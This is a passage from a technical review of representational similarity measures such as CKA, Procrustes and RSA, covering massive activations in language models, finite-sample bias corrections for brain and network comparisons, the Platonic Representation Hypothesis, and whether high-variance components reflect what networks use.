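In Pythia-410M, the bound was almost exact in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prevented the spike in LLaMA3-8B by removing the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token. This change to one token spread out the spectrum of the whole sequence, and the spectrum's entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to the usual 0.02.

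*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why the spike appears at the first token. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and for that token attention reduces to the same linear map in every prompt. That map turns the token's activations towards a direction that the feed-forward layers amplify. In nearly all the models the paper evaluated, the spike appeared whatever the first token was.

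This may explain a difference between ResNets and language models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found a pattern similar to the block structure in Pythia-6.9B, with high CKA among all layers except the first three and the last. But some of the blocks persisted between models of different sizes, whereas those in ResNets were unique to each network. Dominant images vary by seed, but the first token of a given text is the same for every language model. If the CKA scores were computed on inputs that included first tokens, those tokens could produce high CKA both within and between models. Recomputing the scores without them would test this.

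### What removing a coordinate changes

A coordinate can dominate a similarity score and be essential to the model yet carry almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues showed this by changing the massive activations at the layer where they first appear.

| Model | Change to massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 69.0% |
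| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.9% |

The model depends on the spike but not on its small variations from text to text, so the spike works like a constant. This complicates deletion experiments. Deleting the corresponding principal component would replace the first token's value on that component with the average over all tokens, which is close to zero compared with the spike. The model would probably fail, which would make the component seem to hold a great deal of information.

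Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, report a similar case in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. One coordinate is very large at every token through the first half of the network, and many layers have nearly identical activations by cosine similarity. Excluding the coordinate from the comparison lowers the similarity considerably, though the layers remain more alike than those of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing it from the model reduces accuracy on a set of math problems from 83 percent to 0, while removing the largest coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B reduces accuracy by only 4 points.

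In another case, the dominant coordinate had almost no effect on behavior. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, computed the average difference between the activations for negated and affirmative sentences in four languages. Adding this difference to a model's activations during translation makes the model insert a negation, and subtracting it makes the model remove one. In Gemma-3-4B, one coordinate made up 86 to 93 percent of the squared length of these differences. The average cosine between languages was 0.96 with that coordinate, which alone would suggest that the model represents negation almost identically in all four, and 0.64 without it. Setting the coordinate to zero changed the success rate of the intervention by 0.4 percentage points on average.

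The same correction lowered the cosine from 0.97 to 0.67 in Gemma-3-12B but raised it from 0.54 to 0.64 in Gemma-3-1B, where the coordinate's share varied widely between languages. It changed the cosine for two Qwen models and a Llama model by at most 0.002. After correction, all six models had cosines between 0.64 and 0.68, so the large differences between them had come almost entirely from single coordinates.

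How common the problem is depends on the model and the tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components held 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, while in Llama-3-8B it took hundreds to reach that share. That seems to conflict with the spikes that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in nearly every layer of the same Llama model, but the two papers may have used different tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that the tokens mattered for three Gemma models, which had massive activations only when the input included the special token that marks the beginning of a text.

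*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate held a smaller share of the variance in a random sample of tokens, about 9 percent on average and between 1 and 17 percent in individual models. The first principal component must hold at least as much variance as the largest coordinate. In a 1,000-component layer with an exponent of 1, it would hold 13 percent, which is more than the largest coordinate's 9 percent average. The largest coordinate alone therefore does not necessarily dominate CKA in models like those studied.

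Some researchers now routinely correct for large coordinates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA between a language model's activations on clean and altered text. Unlike ordinary CKA, the corrected score can change when the activations are rotated, because a rotation would spread a large coordinate over many others. Ranking by variance is also more likely to find coordinates that are huge at a few tokens than ones that are large at every token, like the one in LLaDA, but centering already removes the constant part of the latter.

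## Errors from too few examples or too few neurons

Researchers compute similarity scores from samples of inputs and neurons. They show a network perhaps a thousand of the images it could process, and an electrode array picks up a few hundred neurons out of millions. Ordinary CKA comes out too high with too few inputs and too low with too few neurons. The size of these errors depends on the eigenspectrum, through the participation ratio.

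### Too few inputs

Two networks with nothing in common should have a CKA of 0, but in a finite sample they score higher. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. For unrelated random matrices with $n$ rows and $p_X$ and $p_Y$ columns, ordinary linear CKA is about

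$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/p_X)(1+n/p_Y)}}.$$

This gives 0.07 with 10 columns, 0.50 with 1,024 and 0.71 with 250,000. If both matrices are very wide, it approaches 1.

The excess comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is a response's inner product with itself, which is positive in every network, so the diagonals agree even when the networks are unrelated. With few inputs, the diagonal makes up a large part of each matrix.

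The same thing happens with brain data. Murphy and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with functional MRI recordings of three people viewing 720 images. Shuffling the images in the recordings, which destroys any real correspondence, lowered ordinary CKA only slightly. With MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, shuffling made no difference. Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds to a general structure that all such recordings share.

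The eigenspectrum offers a simpler explanation. Averaged over all possible shuffles, ordinary CKA is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},$$

where the participation ratios are those of the measured activations. Averaging a centered Gram matrix over every order of the inputs erases everything except its trace, and the normalization turns the traces into participation ratios. Shuffling leaves the eigenspectrum unchanged, so shuffled recordings keep a chance level of their own, which differs from that of random numbers.

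A wider layer therefore has a higher chance level only if the extra units raise its participation ratio. The table gives the expected CKA of two unrelated layers on 1,024 inputs.

| Exponent of both layers | 1,000 components | 8,192 components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat spectrum) | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Errors from too few examples or too few neurons are largest in simulations with independent random units, because the spectra are flat. The middle layers of convolutional networks, where several studies found exponents well below 1, are more prone to these errors than layers with steep spectra.

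The usual correction sets the diagonals to zero. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the uncentered Gram matrices without their diagonals and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, then

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{Tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^T\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^T\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^T\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

is an unbiased estimate of the numerator of CKA. The last two terms do the work of centering without using any input twice. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and in both parts of the denominator, and it can be slightly negative.

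In tests by Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA stayed near 0 for random and shuffled data. It was small but positive for real MRI recordings and about 0 for MEG. Only debiased CKA reproduced the earlier finding that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

### Too few neurons

Murphy and colleagues took these results to mean that debiasing also solves the problem of differing numbers of units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true only when the real similarity is 0.

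The denominator of CKA contains $\|X^TX\|_F^2$, a sum of squared covariances over all pairs of neurons in one system. The sum includes each neuron paired with itself, and these terms are always large. With few neurons, they make up much of the total. The numerator pairs neurons from different systems, so it has no such terms. The denominator is therefore too large and the score too low. If all neurons have the same variance, debiased CKA is about

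$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PR}_X-1}{N_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PR}_Y-1}{N_Y}\right)}},$$

with $N_X$ and $N_Y$ the numbers of recorded neurons and PR the participation ratios of the full populations. Two identical populations with a participation ratio of 34 would score 0.38 with 20 neurons from each, 0.75 with 100 and 0.97 with 1,000.

Ordinary CKA has both errors at once. The appendix by Chun and colleagues gives a long expression for its expected value. If both systems have the same participation ratio and $N$ recorded neurons, and their responses to different inputs have similar lengths, it simplifies to roughly

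$$\frac{c+\mathrm{PR}/n}{1+\mathrm{PR}/n+\mathrm{PR}/N},$$

where $c$ is the true CKA. The next table applies this to a participation ratio of 34.

| Inputs | Neurons recorded | True CKA 0 | True CKA 0.5 | True CKA 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | all | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.003 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

When the true CKA is 0.5, an estimate from 100 inputs and 100 neurons is correct because the error from too few inputs happens to cancel the error from too few neurons. Correcting only the first error would lower the estimate to 0.38.

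Substituting the measured participation ratio into these formulas doesn't solve the problem, because it is too low as well. By the same algebra,

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}+\frac1n+\frac1N,$$

so 100 inputs and 100 neurons turn a participation ratio of 34 into about 20. Chun and colleagues avoid the substitution. Their estimator leaves out every term that uses the same input twice and, in the denominator, every term that uses the same neuron twice.

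They tested the new estimator on electrode recordings from two monkeys. Two separate sets of electrodes in one visual area of one animal should have a CKA of 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator was close to 1 even with very few electrodes. It gave a CKA between the two animals of about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 (an intermediate visual area) and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area that responds to objects.

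The best-matching artificial network layers resembled V1 more than IT, but the monkeys' IT recordings also resembled each other less than their V1 recordings did, by a similar factor. The networks' lower IT scores therefore may not mean that they are poor models of later vision. For V4 and IT, ordinary and debiased CKA were still rising when the analysis used every available electrode.

An artificial layer has no unrecorded units, so a comparison of two complete layers needs only the correction for inputs.

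### How sampling mixes the components

Kang and colleagues work out which components are lost when a recording includes only a few neurons, which a correction factor for the whole score doesn't show. They fix the set of inputs and treat each recorded neuron as a random mixture of the full population's activity. The recording's Gram matrix is then a noisy copy of the population's, with different eigenvectors.

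Let $Q_{ij}$ be the average overlap between the $i$-th pattern in the recording and the $j$-th pattern in the population. If the other system is an artificial network with every unit available, the expected overlaps are

$$M=Q\tilde M,$$

where $\tilde M$ holds the true ones. Each row of $Q$ adds up to 1, so every expected overlap is a weighted average of true overlaps. A row with nearly all its weight in one place belongs to a pattern that has survived. If the weight is spread over hundreds of places, the recorded pattern is a blend of hundreds of true patterns.

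The simplest example has one component with variance $\ell$ while all the others have variance 1. Random matrix theory gives a sharp threshold at

$$\ell=1+\sqrt{n/N}.$$

Below it, the leading pattern in the recording has an overlap of only about $1/n$ with the true one, no better than a random direction. Above it, with $\gamma=n/N$, the overlap is

$$\frac{1-\gamma/(\ell-1)^2}{1+\gamma/(\ell-1)}.$$

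With 1,000 inputs and 250 neurons, the threshold is 3. A component with variance 10 has an overlap of 0.66 with its recorded version, and one with variance 4 has an overlap of 0.24. A component with variance 2 is below the threshold and can't be recovered. Principal component analysis still returns a leading component, but inspecting that component alone doesn't show that it is meaningless.

A power law has no single threshold, because the variances get closer together as rank increases and neighboring patterns mix most easily. For large $N$, pattern $i$ takes on a share of about

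$$\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{N(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)^2}$$

of pattern $j$. In a population with 1,000 components and an exponent of 1, this rough formula implies that only the first three patterns keep more than half of their identity with 100 neurons, and about the first 38 with 10,000. The number of survivors grows only as the square root of the number of neurons. The number of inputs hardly matters for the leading patterns, as Kang and colleagues also found in their calculations for an exponent of 1.2.

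They checked the theory on a trained ResNet-18, where the full population is known. They showed the network CIFAR-10 images, reduced a layer's activations to $N$ random mixtures, and compared the resulting patterns with the originals. The overlaps closely matched the predictions. With few mixtures, CKA between the reduced layer and the full layer was far below 1, even though both came from the same network.

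Sampling neurons does not bias the numerator of CKA. Mixing lowers the overlaps, but sampling also inflates the leading eigenvalues that multiply them, and on average the two changes cancel. The denominator contains only eigenvalues, so it has no lowered overlaps to offset their inflation.

Sampling can reverse an SVCCA ranking because SVCCA has no eigenvalue weights to compensate for the lost overlap. Kang and colleagues constructed one model that shared a simulated brain's first three components and another that shared the next three. The second model had the higher true SVCCA score, but with 200 inputs and 30 neurons the first scored higher because sampling preserved its components better. Sampling shouldn't reverse CKA rankings on average when several complete models are compared with the same recording, since the missing neurons lower every model's score by the same factor.

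### Undoing the mixing

Kang and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse. They assume that the population's eigenspectrum is a power law and find the exponent that best explains the recorded eigenvalues, which determines $Q$. They then search for the table $\tilde M$, with entries between 0 and 1, that brings $Q\tilde M$ closest to the observed overlaps.

In simulations with two identical populations, where the true score is 1, the corrected CKA and SVCCA were close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. The correction also consistently raised the scores when 32 vision models were compared with recordings from V2, the next visual area after V1, using only 20 of the 103 neurons. The true values for these comparisons are unknown.

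The method can't recover the lower components. Unless there are far more neurons than inputs, many different tables $\tilde M$ produce nearly the same $Q\tilde M$, so the data determine only the overlaps of the leading patterns. Kang and colleagues argue that these overlaps are enough for CKA and for SVCCA with ten components, which depend mostly on the leading patterns. They would not be enough for plain CCA or for testing whether two systems share their low-variance features.

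The derivation also assumes a power-law spectrum with an exponent above 1, but many of the convolutional layers described earlier have lower exponents. A spectrum with a few dominant components above a power-law tail breaks the assumption too. Kang and colleagues suggest allowing the exponent to change along the spectrum, but leave this to future work. Even with the right spectrum, the overlaps in a single recording vary randomly around their average, and this variation doesn't disappear as the number of inputs grows.

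### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Chun and colleagues' estimator removes the bias from each of the three terms in CKA, but the resulting CKA estimate is still slightly biased because it divides one term by the square root of the product of the other two. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator can remove this bias completely.

No estimator that uses a fixed number of independent inputs can equal CKA on average for every input distribution. Suppose a fraction $t$ of the inputs comes from one source and the rest from another. The average value of any estimator that uses $n$ independent inputs is then a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$. CKA is generally not a polynomial in $t$, because it is a ratio with a square root in it.

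The centered kernel distance, CKD, leaves out the division. If $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the average product of the two systems' centered inner products over random pairs of inputs, then

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\langle K,K\rangle+\langle L,L\rangle-2\langle K,L\rangle.$$

Each term is an average over inputs and neurons, so leaving out repeated inputs and neurons gives an unbiased estimate of each term, and therefore of their sum. The drawback is that CKD, unlike CKA, depends on the overall scale of the activations.

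Xiong and colleagues also bound the random error. With $\varepsilon=1/n+1/N_X+1/N_Y$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}{}^2\big)<C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right),$$

where $C$ depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. For clearly different systems, the typical error shrinks as $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For nearly identical ones, it shrinks faster, as $\varepsilon$. The dimension of the input space doesn't affect the rate, so comparing responses to natural images need not take vastly more data than comparing responses to simple stimuli.

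With 2,000 images and 100 neurons from each of two animals, $\varepsilon$ in the bound is 0.0205. Doubling the number of images lowers it only to 0.0203, while doubling the neurons lowers it to 0.0105. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of images and neurons about equal, if costs allow. Their tests on trained networks and monkey recordings showed the same diminishing returns from increasing only the images or only the neurons.

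They did not try to find a sharp value for $C$, so the bound can't provide error bars. They suggest estimating those by resampling inputs and neurons together, but this becomes unreliable when the distance is close to zero. Noise that varies between presentations of the same image needn't bias the estimate. One presentation of each image is enough to avoid bias if the noise is independent across neurons, and two are enough if it is correlated.

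### Do large models converge on one representation?

Finite-sample errors bear on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across vision and language. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models had higher similarity scores with vision models.

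More capable models are usually also wider and deeper. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that both width and depth can raise the scores by chance. Width does so through the participation ratio. Depth does so because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

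To correct for width, they shuffle the inputs of one model a few hundred times and record the similarity score each time. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated version of an observed score $s$ is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

To correct for depth, they apply the same shuffle to all layers, find the highest score again and use those maxima to set $\tau$.

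For a single pair of complete layers with equal participation ratios, this rescaling nearly undoes the error from too few inputs. The expected score is $(c+g)/(1+g)$ with $g=\mathrm{PR}/n$, and the average shuffled score is about $g/(1+g)$. Substituting these into the formula gives $c$, which explains why Gröger and colleagues found close agreement between calibrated and debiased CKA in simulations. Shuffling can't correct for missing neurons, as Xiong and colleagues note, but this doesn't affect artificial networks when every unit is available.

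Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, using 204 pairings of a vision model and a language model. Some layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability ranking.

They also used three measures that compare only nearest neighbors. Mutual k-nearest neighbors is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbors that are the same in both models. Cycle-kNN checks whether a step to a neighbor in one model can lead back to the starting input in the other. CKNNA is a form of CKA restricted to neighboring inputs.

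| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairings) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Cycle-kNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

SVCCA also lost its upward trend, but the neighbor measures kept theirs. Results were similar with video models instead of image models, although the trend in neighbor agreement was clear only for the larger ones. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

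The results weaken the case for global convergence without ruling it out, since a correlation of 0.45 is lower than 0.86 but still positive. Linear and debiased CKA estimate the same quantity, but after calibration one shows a moderate trend and the other shows none, so the size of the remaining trend depends on how CKA is estimated. All 204 pairings scored significantly above chance on both global and neighbor measures, so vision and language models do share some global structure. It is unclear whether they share more of it as they improve.

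Calibration had less to correct in the neighbor measures. For unrelated models, the expected share of mutual neighbors is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs, whatever the width or eigenspectrum. Width is therefore unlikely to explain the trend in these measures. But the correlation with capability shows only that better language models tend to agree more with vision models, not how many neighbors the models share.

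Gröger and colleagues go further and argue that the models agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart they are. As evidence, they report that RBF CKA with a small bandwidth shows no alignment after calibration. But at a small enough bandwidth, even shuffled layers have an RBF CKA close to 1, so real agreement about short distances can raise the score only slightly.

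## Whether high-variance components are the ones that matter

Linear CKA and the Procrustes distance give more weight to components with more variance, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Some argue that variance is a fair guide to importance because training enlarges the directions a network depends on. Others argue that variance mostly reflects how easy a feature was to learn or how early the network learned it, and that a network can depend just as heavily on low-variance features.

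### The case for variance

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) summarize the view that training expands the directions that help with a task and leaves random directions unchanged or shrinks them. On this view, networks with different random starting weights end up with similar leading components and different lower ones. They caution that a network's design affects its spectrum independently of learning, and that a normalization step can rescale any direction arbitrarily.

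Harvey and colleagues give a more precise justification by showing that CKA is the average agreement between optimal linear readouts from the two layers. Their result assumes that the only penalty on the readouts is for large weights, and that the targets $z$ are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance.

Under the first assumption, the best weights are $X^Tz/(nb)$, where $b$ is the size of the penalty. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, takes its first step in exactly this direction. CKA therefore compares readouts that have barely begun to learn. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent has fitted a fraction

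$$f_i=1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$$

of the part of the target that lies along pattern $u_i$. Putting these fractions in place of the eigenvalues in the formula for CKA gives the average agreement after $t$ steps. Take the two layers with 1,000 components and an exponent of 1 that share only their ten leading patterns, and let $\eta=1/\lambda_1$.

| Steps of training | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 (linear CKA) | 0.94 |
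| 10 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| until convergence (mean squared CCA) | 0.01 |

Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, but this supports CKA's emphasis on them only for a readout trained with early stopping or a strong weight penalty.

The second assumption, that targets are uncorrelated, is also restrictive because two nearly identical photographs can then have unrelated targets, whereas in real tasks similar inputs usually have similar targets. If two layers share their patterns and the targets have variance $\tau_i$ along pattern $u_i$, with no correlation between patterns, the weight on that pattern becomes $\lambda_i\mu_i\tau_i$ instead of $\lambda_i\mu_i$. Tasks that depend on small components would then give those components more weight. Harvey and colleagues outline a version with smooth targets but leave a full investigation to future work.

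An average over tasks can also differ greatly from the result for a single task. In the example above, CKA is 0.94, but if the target is the eleventh pattern of one layer, the readout from the other layer produces only zeros. Conversely, networks A and B from the four-photograph example have a CKA of only 0.22, yet readouts trained to tell dogs from trucks produce the same pattern in both, nine times larger in A. Harvey and colleagues show that the agreement on the best and worst possible tasks is given by the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the symmetrized product of the two layers' Gram matrices, after normalization by the penalty.

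The Procrustes distance $P$ gives a guarantee about the average. If both layers have a total variance of 1 and $D$ is the average squared difference between the readouts' outputs, with $b=1$, then

$$\frac{P^4}{R}\le D\le\frac{4P^2-P^4}{R},$$

where $R$, which is at least 2, is the participation ratio of the difference between the two Gram matrices. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees similar readouts on average. The converse depends on $R$. A $D$ of 0.01 limits $P^2$ to 0.14 if $R$ is 2, but only to 1 if $R$ is 100, and $P^2$ can never exceed 2.

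Xiong and colleagues note that the squared difference has the same interpretation for their centered kernel distance. They also say they are not arguing that this measure should be preferred in general.

### An easy feature and a hard one

The clearest evidence against equating variance with importance comes from networks trained on tasks that the experimenters fully specified. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small fully connected network to compute two features of a list of 32 binary values, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant.

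The network learned to classify both features perfectly on new inputs. Its last hidden layer feeds a linear classifier for each feature, so the two features play the same role there. The researchers measured each feature's share of the variance by using linear regression to predict the layer's activations from the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent.

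The network used the hard feature even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the predicted activations with and without a feature, then added a multiple of it to the activations or subtracted one. This could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected if the activations for its two values lie closer together.

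Learning order explains part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The rest comes largely from the many ways to compute the hard feature. Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, and a network can group them in different ways while computing it. When the researchers counted the variance explained by all 16 combinations, and also trained on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. The 5 percent therefore understates how much of the layer's activity is involved in the hard computation. But an analyst who knew only the final feature would still measure 5 percent, and listing the combinations requires knowing the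 feature.

Rare features also had less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Some of this difference would arise even if both moved the activations the same distance. A feature that is present in a fraction $q$ of inputs and moves the activations a distance $\Delta$ has variance $q(1-q)\Delta^2$. At the same distance, a feature present in 10 percent of inputs has 36 percent as much variance as one present in half of them, and a feature present in one input in 10,000 has 0.04 percent as much.

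Variance isn't a reliable measure of difficulty either. In plain convolutional networks trained to report the color, texture and shape in images, color, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, shape accounted for the most, although they too learned color first. In the fully connected networks, combining the Adam optimizer with dropout, which switches off random units during training, could leave the hard feature with slightly more variance than the easy one by the end of training. In transformers that reported several features in sequence, the features reported earlier had more variance, even though output order doesn't indicate how much a feature matters.

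### What the imbalance does to PCA, regression and RSA

A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved to even lower-ranked components.

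Regression has the same problem. A model of this network that contained only the easy feature would predict more than half the variance in its activations, and adding the hard feature would raise that by about five percentage points. Anyone choosing between models by explained variance could easily dismiss the hard feature as a minor refinement, even though a model without it gets one of the network's two outputs completely wrong.

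Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on the easy task, the hard task or both. Networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look particularly similar even to each other. In a second comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

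The deletion formula gives similar results for other measures. Suppose we compare a layer that has only two components, an easy feature with ten times the variance of a hard one, to a layer that has just one of them.

| Measure | Both features vs. easy only | Both features vs. hard only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| NBS | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Mean squared CCA | 1 | 1 |

CCA removes the bias towards the easy feature, but it doesn't detect that a feature is missing. It would also do badly in a real layer because it ignores variance, which biases it towards noise. This network's two output units can depend on at most two directions of the previous layer, and the 2025 paper points out that all the others are irrelevant to the network's behavior. In a layer with 64 active directions, those two would have only 3 percent of the weight in mean squared CCA. Switching RSA from Euclidean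 to cosine distances gave qualitatively similar results.

The paper concludes that the features PCA or regression finds are real and that the network uses them, but that these methods may miss others. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into interpretable features, have a similar weakness, according to Lampinen and colleagues, because training rewards them for reconstructing high-variance activity. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose their targets with the same variance-based tools. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of others, making that feature look like the only cause.

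Lampinen and colleagues describe homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer perform arbitrary calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate state contains the information needed for the result, but none of it is readable without the key. This shows only that computation doesn't require readable representations. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces anything like it.

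A feature's variance does affect what other systems learn from a layer. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature, particularly when both features were highly predictive. This fits the readout interpretation of CKA. A feature's variance indicates how readily a new readout will learn to use it, but the network's own output weights can be larger to compensate for low variance.

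### A benchmark with 24 measures

If one weighting were generally right, measures that use it should do best across many kinds of test. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as citations between papers). Two of their six tests check whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions among networks that differ only in their seeds. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks that had different training:

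- with correct or partly random labels
- with an added cue that gives away the label more or less reliably
- with different amounts of data augmentation, meaning random alterations to the training inputs.

The sixth checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

No measure ranked first in every domain. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Orthogonal Procrustes was in the top half for all three. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's set of nearest neighbors in the two networks, ranked first for images. Distance correlation was the most consistent, ranking second for language and images and third for graphs. It is closely related to CKA but compares centered tables of distances rather than of squared distances.

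Measures that ignore variance or give it less weight mostly did worse. PWCCA ranked between 16th and 22nd, and the eigenspace overlap score, which weights all components equally, between 14th and 23rd. These results favor some weighting by variance in general, but they differ too much between individual networks to choose a particular weighting. The table shows two of the tests for BERT and ResNet-18. The first two columns are rank correlations with differences in predicted probabilities. The last two show how well a measure separates networks by their reliance on the added cue, with 1 for perfect separation.

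| Measure | Predictions, BERT | Predictions, ResNet-18 | Cue, BERT | Cue, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Distance correlation | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The cue test comes closest to showing whether two networks rely on the same features, which is what an interpreter would want to know. All five measures separate the ResNets almost perfectly. For BERT, CKA and PWCCA do only a little better than chance, which is about 0.29 or less because the test has at least three groups of five networks.

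Small preprocessing choices also change the rankings. For images, Procrustes ranked sixth when each matrix was scaled to the same norm and 11th without scaling, but the unscaled version did better for language and graphs. Klabunde and colleagues used only the last hidden layer in all but the layer-distance test. They also acknowledge that training conditions don't fully determine what a network learns. Two networks in the same group may therefore have different internal solutions, and a measure that correctly gave them a low similarity score would lose points.

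### How much depends on the reader

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the dependence on a readout explicit. The usable information in a layer $Z$ about a target $Y$ is the amount by which access to the layer lowers the prediction loss. If $L_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest loss that any predictor in a chosen family $\mathcal V$ can reach when it predicts $Y$, the usable information is

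$$L_{\mathcal V}(\text{without }Z)-L_{\mathcal V}(\text{with }Z).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictors, information that takes a nonlinear calculation to extract doesn't count.

Two layers are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task once the other is available. A practical test is stitching, which trains a map from a layer of one network into the later layers of another and compares the resulting accuracy with the original network's. Stitching has to work in both directions to show similarity, because one layer can contain all the information in the other and more. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks, stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other.

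Representational similarity is then the special case in which the task is to reconstruct the input. Almudévar and Ortega prove that, under certain conditions on $\mathcal V$, it is sufficient for functional similarity on any task that the input determines, but not necessary, because two networks can solve a task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details. In their experiments, almost all pairs with representational similarity near 1 kept more than 95 percent of the original accuracy after stitching, as did many pairs with low similarity.

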